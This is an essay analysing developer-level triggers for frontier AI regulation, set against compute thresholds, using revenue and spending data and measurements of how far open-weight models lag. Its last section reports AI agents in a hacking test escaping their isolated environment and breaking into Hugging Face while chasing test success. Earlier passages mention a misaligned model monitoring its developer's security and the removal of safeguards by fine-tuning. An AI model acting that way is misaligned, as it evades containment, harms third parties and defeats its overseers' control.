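A trigger based on a firm's total spending on compute avoids nearly all these questions. If a laboratory spends $250 million on training runs, $450 million on experiments and $500 million on answering customers' queries, its total is $1.2 billion, and moving money from one activity to another does not change it. A laboratory that replaced half its pretraining with longer reasoning would therefore remain covered. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, and it supports part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's wider case for regulating firms.

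The advantage shrinks once legislators restrict which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers research and development, so it would include this laboratory's training runs, experiments, salaries and data, but probably not the $500 million for customers. The original New York law counted only compute for training frontier models. Firms divide their computation very differently. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that inference took 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, whereas OpenAI apparently used most of its compute for experiments in 2024. Counting all inference also has a drawback, because it would cover a company that develops nothing and spends $1 billion running a downloaded chatbot for its customers.

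Revenue reflects inference only indirectly. Customers' payments for long reasoning count as revenue, but a laboratory earns nothing from inference that it uses for its own research or that investors fund while the product is free. California's test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory that became successful in January might not have the heavier duties until the following January.

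Ord expects inference-time scaling to change the industry's economics, which could weaken both kinds of test. Software companies and AI laboratories have had high development costs and low costs for each extra customer, which favours a few big firms. If more of the computation happens when a model answers, costs rise with the number of customers and a developer needs less money to start. This may leave more room for smaller laboratories, which could train a modest model well and let customers pay for the computation that makes it powerful. Such a laboratory might be below every threshold when it released the model.

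### Who can afford heavy inference

The total price of extra inference compute depends on how many questions need it. If a model with 500 billion parameters normally answers a question in 1,000 tokens, multiplying the computation by 10,000 means writing 10 million tokens. That takes about 10^19 operations and would cost about $7 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for training compute. Real prices would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, and the seller adds a margin. Even at ten times the price, a thousand such answers would cost $70,000.

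Offering the same service to everyone, at a billion questions a day, would cost $7 billion a day at the lower price. Ord explains that a developer that uses 100 times the computation for each task can run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. Only firms with very large data centres could make heavy inference a standard product, which is relevant to how concentrated computing power is. OpenAI once charged ten times as much for access to its version with the most inference, and Ord expects richer users to keep getting better answers.

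A small group that wants help with one dangerous project could rent a model for $70,000. It would have trained nothing, might have no revenue and would spend far less than $1 billion on research, so no compute threshold, training-cost threshold or developer-level trigger would cover it. Regulators could reach it only through the company that runs the model, for instance by requiring that company to identify customers who buy unusual amounts of inference. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for 15 of them. But those ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill. A group that downloaded an open model and rented its own chips could remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the chip provider would then be the only company able to notice.

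## Whether measures of firm size hold steady

A laboratory that shifts computation from training to answering questions still has to pay for it, which is one reason to expect a test based on firm size to last. Ball and Ramakrishnan assume that the leading firms' spending changes more slowly than their models do, but they gave no data to support this. Company filings and outside estimates now give some idea of how fast revenue and spending have changed.

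### Revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in late 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The yearly figures below come from CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the nine-month figure from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compared with California's $500 million threshold |
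|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 8 percent of it |
| 2024 | $386 million | 77 percent of it |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 9 times |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 66 times |

If California's law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it out of the group with the heavier duties, assuming no larger company controlled it. Its sales were already much higher by then. Its run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, rose from $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 to $5 billion by August, according to company figures quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). InterCapital, an investment firm, puts it at $47 billion by late May 2026.

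A company with $500 million in yearly sales would have been half Anthropic's size at the start of 2025 and about a hundredth of its size 17 months later. The threshold at first missed a leading developer and later covered firms far smaller than one, with hardly any time in between when it would have covered only the leaders. To stay at half of Anthropic's run rate, the threshold would have needed to rise to $23.5 billion.

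A schedule of increases written into the law would probably not have helped, because even Anthropic underestimated its own growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports company targets of about $15.2 billion for 2026 and $38.9 billion for 2027, which the article treats as ambitious. Anthropic passed the 2026 figure by the end of June.

Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. But at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

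Legislators could choose a higher figure, which would take longer to go out of date but would also miss leading developers for longer. Appenzeller and Perault mention proposed thresholds of $5 million in Colorado and $100 billion in Texas. Anthropic was above the Colorado figure by 2023. At its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, it is still below the Texas figure, which some retailers and oil companies exceed.

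### Research and compute spending

A laboratory's spending rises earlier than its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024, on revenue of under $500 million, implies costs of about $3.4 billion, so the company would probably have met the $1 billion sample trigger. But spending at the leading firms has also grown very quickly.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. $1 billion was therefore about 15 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but is about 2 percent of its commitment for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training,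 research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's total grew by about 2.7x a year over this period, and Anthropic's research compute grew by 4.9x a year. The number of operations in the largest training runs has historically grown by about 4x a year. These figures don't support the idea that budgets change more slowly than the number of operations a compute threshold counts, though two companies in a boom are a small sample.

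Whether a $1 billion spending threshold becomes over-inclusive depends on how many firms are just below it and how fast they are growing. Fast growth among the largest developers alone does not make it over-inclusive. If OpenAI's spending rises from $5 billion to $50 billion and every smaller developer stays below $1 billion, the threshold still covers the same firms.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives research compute spending for two Chinese developers, based on documents they published before listing their shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Neither figure includes salaries or other research costs. At that time, a $1 billion threshold would have fallen in the wide gap between these firms and OpenAI. If their budgets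 tripled every year, compute alone would take Z.ai past $1 billion in about a year and a half and MiniMax in under two years.

Large companies whose models trail the frontier could cross the threshold sooner. Companies such as Apple and Amazon train general-purpose models for their own products, and either could spend more than $1 billion a year on that work without ever producing the best model. The trigger would then cover them because of how much they spend, and more firms will be in this position as the cost of competing rises. A test of total research spending would also cover drug makers and carmakers, but the sample trigger counts only work on models for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would stay outside.

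How much a firm spends in a year also depends on accounting choices. The press reports behind Epoch AI's estimate put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at $1 billion, after the company had spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted $2 billion. A developer near a spending threshold could therefore exceed it if the law counted what the developer paid, but not if it counted the expense in the developer's accounts.

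Owning hardware creates a similar problem. Z.ai's $216 million consists of fees to outside computing services, and its prospectus does not separately report the cost of the machines it owns and uses for research. SpaceX builds data centres and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. A law that counted all spending on compute would need a rule for whether to attribute that spending to the owner, the tenant or both.

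Spending on shared computers is also hard to divide between research and customer use. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split. Auditors could check a company's method, but two companies with the same machines and projects could still report different research budgets. The choice of method matters little for Anthropic, which is far above $1 billion on any method, but it could determine whether a firm with $1.5 billion of compute and a growing number of customers falls above or below that line.

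### The cost of a run and the spending of a firm

DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million for V3 is a well-known example of how little one can learn about a developer from a single figure. That cost is far below the $100 million training-cost floors. Even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic 2024 price, $6 million buys only about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold.

Appenzeller and Perault estimate the costs of another DeepSeek model, which the company made by training Meta's openly released Llama on reasoning generated by R1. They think the final training run probably cost under $1,000, the research needed to produce the reasoning very likely cost millions, and all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. They don't itemize the last figure, which includes Meta's spending and so is not an estimate of DeepSeek's own budget.

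Final runs are cheap beside total research because developers also pay for experiments, training data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the final-run share for three companies:

| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final training runs | Approximate cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | $480 million |
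| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | $32 million |

The estimated cost of each run is its number of operations divided by the number a chip performs in an hour at realistic efficiency, multiplied by the hourly rent for a chip. A chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at 25 percent of its peak, performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost $22 million at $2 an hour, three times the figure that Heim and Koessler gave for the same run.

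The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 percent. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. Without the developer's records, an outsider could hardly tell whether such a run crossed a training-cost threshold.

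A follower that skips experiments a leader has already paid for should spend a larger share of its budget on the final training run. MiniMax's high share fits this prediction, and Denain and Wu note Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai's share does not fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

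If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as these companies' runs, that research compute would have cost between $27 million and $63 million. This estimate leaves out salaries and any other models DeepSeek was training, so it is too crude to establish the firm's total budget. But a developer could spend ten times the cost of such a run and still be far below $1 billion.

DeepSeek has grown since. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that annualized revenue reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) puts the new funding at about $7.4 billion, while trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* (2026) gives $12 billion. Even the lower sum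 would pay for $1 billion of research a year for seven years.

A spending trigger may therefore cover DeepSeek from 2026. If its 2026 revenue passes $500 million, it would meet the revenue test in January 2027, two years after R1 brought it worldwide attention. The Bommasani group's worry about small firms with influential models is thus partly justified, even if such firms eventually become large. A firm-size test can miss them while they are catching up and cover them only after customers and investors have noticed them.

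### Splitting a firm to stay below the line

A developer with $1.8 billion of research spending could try to put half of it into each of two companies. The state laws address this for revenue by adding together the revenue of affiliates. For spending, Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on older legal doctrines. These include the common control tests of banking law and veil piercing, which lets a court disregard a sham company's separate identity. They also include substantive consolidation, which lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law's integrated enterprise test, which treats companies as one employer if they share ownership, management, operations and control over staff.

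The labour test is perhaps the closest match, because American courts use it to decide whether related companies together have enough employees for a statute to apply. Veil piercing would be less useful to a regulator that needs to know in advance who has duties, because courts apply it case by case, usually after something has gone wrong. A clear affiliates clause in the statute would avoid most of that delay.

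These doctrines mainly catch companies with a common owner, but independent companies can also divide the work by contract. Appenzeller and Perault describe models that several developers train in turn, and ask how much a model cost if one firm spent $10 million fine-tuning it after another had spent $40 million on pretraining. They raise this problem as an objection to training-cost thresholds, but it also applies to a test of a firm's spending. Two unrelated firms could each spend $700 million on different stages of one model, and neither would meet the sample trigger.

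Large investors without control are another difficult case. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's outside investors, apart from a Chinese state fund, had to invest through a partnership run by the firm's founder and received no voting rights. The battery maker CATL and the technology company Tencent, two of the largest, would not become affiliates through that investment, so their revenue would not count. Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic, but under the structure planned for its share sale, the seven co-founders would control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Leaving out the investors' revenue makes more sense if the test is meant to identify who develops the models than if it is meant to identify who can afford to comply.

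A developer could also stay under the threshold by timing its spending. A $1.6 billion project that runs from October to March might count as $800 million in each of two calendar years. The 36-month period in Ball's federal bill would count that spending together, which is a good reason to prefer a longer period.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply that evasion would be obvious is persuasive while only a handful of firms are near the spending threshold. If industry spending keeps rising and the threshold stays fixed, dozens of firms may have budgets close to $1 billion, and a regulator will find it harder to tell a sham division from an ordinary joint project.

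### What the banking comparison shows

Ball and Ramakrishnan use banking to explain why a regulator might supervise a whole firm. American banking law has also used a size threshold for long enough to show how one can change over time. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied stricter federal supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, in response to complaints that the old one imposed heavy costs on regional banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, less than the new threshold, when it failed in March 2023.

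The original bank-asset threshold lasted eight years, which supports the idea that firm-size thresholds can be fairly stable, but Congress then raised it fivefold. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by the same factor in the first eight months of 2025, so bank assets are a poor guide to how quickly an AI company's revenue or budget will change.

Silicon Valley Bank also shows that a firm can be dangerous for reasons that a size measure leaves out. The bank roughly tripled its assets in two years and invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Many of its customers were technology companies with deposits far above the insured limit, and they tried to withdraw their money at almost the same time. A bank of the same size with more varied customers and safer investments might have survived. Similarly, two AI developers with equal research budgets may differ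 greatly in what their models can do and how well they protect those models.

Silicon Valley Bank would have been above the old threshold. Stricter rules might have made it safer, but nobody can be sure that they would have prevented its failure. Even after the threshold was raised, the Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and supervisors were already examining Silicon Valley Bank.

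The comparison with banks is weakest on what the threshold measures. A bank's assets are directly related to the harm its failure could cause, because they roughly match what it owes to depositors and other lenders. An AI developer's revenue or research budget has no such connection to the number of people its models could help someone injure. Banks below the threshold also remain under supervision, and deposit insurance protects most of their customers. But if an AI law had only a developer-level trigger, a developer just below the threshold would have no duties unless another law applied.

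## Whether the largest firms stay ahead in capability

A threshold on revenue or research spending covers the firms with the most money. It will keep covering the developers that legislators had in mind only if those firms also keep building the most capable models. Falling training costs could make that more or less likely, because they let small firms catch up but also let large firms build even more capable models.

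### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the two possibilities with a simple model. They treat an AI system's performance, p, as a function of the money, i, that its developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper, a dollar buys more computing operations, and as algorithms improve, the same number of operations yields better performance. Either change lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets a given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect. For example, training a program to label ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 almost anyone could afford the 2017 result,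 but a laboratory with $1,000 to spend could train something better.

Suppose a large firm spends $1 billion a year on training compute and a small one spends $100 million. As in the earlier cost calculation, better algorithms and cheaper chips together make each dollar of training 4.2 times as effective every year. After about 1.6 years, the small firm can match anything the large firm could have trained at the start. But the large firm's money also goes ten times further by then, so it still has a tenfold advantage and will usually be first to any new capability that needs more compute. With constant budgets, the small firm stays 1.6 years behind. If R is the ratio of the two budgets and g is the yearly growth in what a dollar buys, then:

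lag = log R / log g

Faster progress shortens the small firm's lag but does not remove it. At g = 10, the firm would be one year behind. Efficiency gains that make a compute threshold obsolete may therefore leave the order of the firms unchanged, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's premise that the leading firms change slowly.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Both firms must keep their budgets constant, benefit equally from new algorithms and chips, and use only models they trained themselves. Extra compute must also keep bringing worthwhile gains. Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens when these assumptions fail.

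Large developers have in fact increased their spending faster than others. If the large firm in the example multiplied its budget by 3.6 each year while the small firm's stayed the same, the small firm would need about three and a half years to match what the large firm could do one year from now, so its lag would have grown to two and a half years. Algorithmic ideas also spread less freely than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. However, a small firm can use models that others have released openly, and a criminal or a foreign government might steal one.

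A performance ceiling would let followers catch up completely. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the usual budget could barely improve on that. In a field such as share trading, however, a firm may earn most of the profit by being only slightly better than its rivals.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models face something close to a ceiling because the returns to compute diminish. By "meek" models they mean those whose developers have small budgets. They use a published relationship between training compute, C, and loss, the model's error at predicting text:

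loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7. Because the exponent is small, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30 percent of the rest.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8x a year. The table shows the difference, calculated from their formula.

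| Years after the start | Training budget of the growing developer | Its advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |

The advantage peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the gap in spending keeps growing. By year 20 the advantage would be about 0.01, but the developer whose spending grows would then have to spend over $100 trillion on one model. Spending will stop growing well before that. Gundlach and colleagues find that even stopping the growth after five years makes little difference to the advantage.

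Because loss doesn't directly measure useful ability, they also convert it into scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap in scores again widens and then closes, though the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They are less sure about models trained with reinforcement learning, which can go beyond imitating human text, and about contests in which one AI system tries to exploit another's weaknesses.

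Their own data are inconclusive. The gap between cheap models and the best overall had narrowed when they measured cost by the price of using a model. It looked constant or even seemed to be widening when they used parameter count as a rough guide to training compute. They also expect a "governance window" in which a few large organisations are well ahead and regulators can concentrate on them. A firm-size trigger would suit that period but would work less well once many small developers had caught up.

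### What would tell the two accounts apart

The large and small firms in the earlier example can appear to converge even if the time lag between them never shrinks. Suppose they begin with training runs of 10^26 and 10^25 operations. The formula gives a difference in loss of 0.043. After five years of 4.2x annual progress, the difference falls to 0.014, but the small firm is still 1.6 years behind.

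*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, proves a general version of this point. If a performance measure has an upper limit, as a test scored out of 100 does, the scores of developers with fast-growing and slow-growing compute eventually converge. If it has no limit, they converge only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow rate, where C is compute. The proof for unlimited measures assumes reasonably regular growth.

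Researchers can often describe the same ability by a model's error rate or by the length of task it can complete. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose that the small firm's model fails at 1 percent of steps and the large firm's at 0.7 percent, roughly the difference that ten times the compute would make. At even odds, they can complete tasks of about 69 and 99 steps. If their error rates fall to 0.1 and 0.07 percent, those lengths rise to about 690 and 990 steps. The gap in error rates is then a tenth of what it was, while the gap in task length is ten times larger.

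A customer who needs only short, reliable answers would soon stop caring which firm made the model, but one who wants a model to do a month's work would still pay for a better one. Something similar has already happened in chess, where programs may keep improving for a long time but one running on a cheap phone can beat the world champion.

Because both accounts predict a narrowing gap on ordinary benchmarks, observing one doesn't tell us which account is right. Two better tests would be whether the leaders' advantage shrinks on a scale without a ceiling, and whether new abilities continue to appear first at the firms that spend the most. Fogelson and colleagues also want better evidence on how revenue rises with compute. If customers stop paying enough extra for the best model, the leaders will have less reason to outspend everyone else, and the gap in compute may shrink too. If firms kept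 their algorithms secret, convergence would be slower but would still happen as long as some progress reached everyone.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of catch-up lag, the time followers take to match a new capability, compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This comparison only roughly approximates the lag between large and small firms, because Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models too.

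Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher estimated score than the model it was compared with, the 2026 lag rose to six months.

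The gap in index points was about 7 in Epoch AI's earlier comparison and 8 in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. The gap is useful evidence because the index has no fixed maximum. It shows no sign of convergence, but a one-point rise is too small to establish that the leaders are pulling away. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals roughly seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate of the lag.

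The true lag of open-weight models may be longer than the measured one. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The leading laboratories also do not always release their most capable models.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a lag of six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got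 only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also said that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. It could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks.

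Later tests suggest the warning was justified. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and of about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built furniture.

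| What the test measured | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking, AISI | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
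| Visual reasoning, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

The cyber figures come from methods too different to show a trend, but they all put the best followers less than a year behind. Those followers are therefore frontier developers under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

These lags are much shorter than the two-firm model predicts. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. General progress of 4.2x a year would make up for only a 1.6-fold difference in budgets in four months, or a 2.3-fold difference in seven. Followers must have other advantages, such as distillation, knowing which methods work, or practice on the benchmarks. Some of these bring real gains in capability, but practice on the benchmarks may not.

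### Who leads, and with how much compute

In Epoch AI's data for late May 2026, the closed models near the top of the index came from companies with very large budgets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

A different index put Anthropic first in mid-June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page that uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, but by then the closed leaders had moved well past GPT-5.4. A model can therefore match an older one quickly and still be far behind the best.

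Rank within the leading group does not follow computing power. Google controlled the most AI computing power as of April 2026, mainly through chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet in late May its best model scored slightly below OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 150. Both estimates are speculative, but they differ nearly eightfold. A large budget seems to get a firm into the leading group without determining its rank there, and a spending threshold relies only on the link between budget and membership in the group.

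Few companies can pay for the largest data centres. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces posts in which Epoch AI says three sites set size records in quick succession: Colossus 1, Anthropic and Amazon's shared site at New Carlisle, and Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The expense makes it hard for a newcomer to take the lead, although a developer can rent computing power instead of building data centres.

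Followers need much less computing power, and they differ greatly in size. On the same day in April 2026, Alibaba, a retail and cloud conglomerate, released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. The models scored 150 and 152 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has also released open-weight models. It was not previously a frontier AI developer, but it would pass a $500 million revenue test on its phone sales alone.

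Epoch AI's estimates also show that a follower can easily stay below a compute threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, and scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. A spending threshold of $1 billion would not necessarily cover such developers either, since Z.ai was spending far less on research compute a year before it released GLM-5.2.

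### If AI does the research

Anything that speeds up algorithmic research could change these lags considerably, and AI may come to do some of this research itself. Pilz and colleagues mention that large developers might use their best models as automated workers to improve their own chips and algorithms. These developers would have the strongest models first, plenty of chips to run many copies, and little reason to publish the results.

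Suppose automated research doubles the large firm's efficiency each year, on top of the 4.2x that both firms get from shared progress, and the large firm keeps its discoveries secret. With constant budgets, its tenfold advantage in effective compute would grow to 80-fold in three years, leaving the small firm about three years behind instead of 1.6. If both firms got the extra doubling, because they could use equally good research models or because the discoveries spread quickly, the small firm would be only about 13 months behind.

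Some evidence suggests that AI already helps the leaders with their engineering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would have taken very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This comes from a single project, and more code does not necessarily mean better algorithms. Laboratories' figures for how much of their research AI now does are self-reported, and they cannot show whether rivals are gaining as much.

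Outside developers can buy access to many of the coding models that the leading firms use, and an open-weight model of similar quality may follow within months. The leaders' advantage would probably grow most if they used their strongest research models only internally. Followers could not then use those models or train on their answers, and published estimates of the lag would not include the difference because researchers cannot test unreleased models.

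## Whether the gravest risks come from the firms in the lead

Followers match the best models within about four to seven months, so a dangerous capability that appears first at a leading firm is unlikely to stay there. Ball and Ramakrishnan's premise that the risks frontier AI law addresses arise mainly in the leading firms therefore depends partly on when a capability is most dangerous. That may be while it is new and poorly understood, or later, when thousands of people have it.

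### New risk and spread risk

A new risk appears when a model can do something harmful that no earlier model could do. Its developer does not yet know which safeguards will work, and likely targets have had no time to prepare. A spread risk grows as more people obtain a capability that already exists. Most of them will do no harm with it, but the chance that someone does increases with the number of people who have it.

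A capability can become more dangerous after it spreads beyond the leading firms. Suppose five leading firms have a new capability, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a year. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.5 percent. If 100,000 people later download a model with the same capability, and each has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 percent. These figures are invented, and the risk per person may fall over time as software companies fix weaknesses and governments prepare.

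A developer-level trigger suits new risks because only a few firms, nearly all with large budgets, can create them. It does little about risks that spread through downloaded models, because most people who download a model have no AI revenue or research budget to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats both kinds of risk as serious. Its priorities include developers' growing use of AI to automate their own safety work, and open-weight models, which carry risks across borders and can't be recalled.

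### The coverage window

Suppose the leading developer reaches a dangerous capability, A, at month 0. A small developer releases an open-weight model with the same capability at month 4, and others do so by month 7. The leader reaches another dangerous capability, B, at month 6, and followers match it between months 10 and 13.

| Months | Who has A | Who has B | What a $1 billion research-spending trigger covers |
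|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The leader | Nobody | Every developer with A |
| 4 to 6 | The leader, the first small developer and anyone who downloads its model | Nobody | Only the leader |
| 6 to 10 | A growing number of developers and users | The leader | Every developer with B, but few of those with A |
| 10 to 13 | Many developers and users | The leader and the first followers | Only the leader |

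During the first four months, the law can require the leader to test the model, protect it from theft and warn the government before anyone else has capability A. After month 4, these duties still apply to the leader, but a malicious user can get A elsewhere. When the leader develops capability B, it is ahead again because the followers have copied only A.

If the leader reaches a new dangerous capability every six months and the first small follower always matches it four months later, firms covered by the law will have exclusive control of at least one such capability two-thirds of the time. With a seven-month lag, they will always have one. But firms outside the law will keep gaining the older capabilities. After two years with the four-month lag, four capabilities will have spread beyond the covered firms, and only the newest will still be exclusive to the leader.

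The window may be longer than the measured lag if the leader uses a model internally for months before releasing it. It closes immediately if the leader publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them.

### Why the leaders may remain the main source

Internal use creates risks before outsiders can study a model or prepare for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer using a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways the developer did not intend, to build new models or monitor the developer's own cybersecurity. The fault could then affect later models and the systems meant to detect it. An employee working for a hostile group could have a similar effect by secretly taking control of the process that checks models for dangerous behaviour.

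Theft turns a new risk into a spread risk. Someone who copied the leader's model at month 1 would have A three months before the first follower, without the restrictions the leader places on customers. A stolen training method could be even more valuable because the thief could use it to build stronger models. Better security at the leading firm would delay both kinds of spread, and a law with a developer-level trigger can require that security.

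The leading firms' systems may also be dangerous because so many people rely on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system with hundreds of millions of users that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker who learned to manipulate it could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no unusual ability to design weapons. This risk depends on how widely people use the system, so it could persist at a large firm whose models had fallen behind. Revenue is probably a better measure of this risk than training compute.

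### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company had never intended to release. The agents were trying to pass their tests, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

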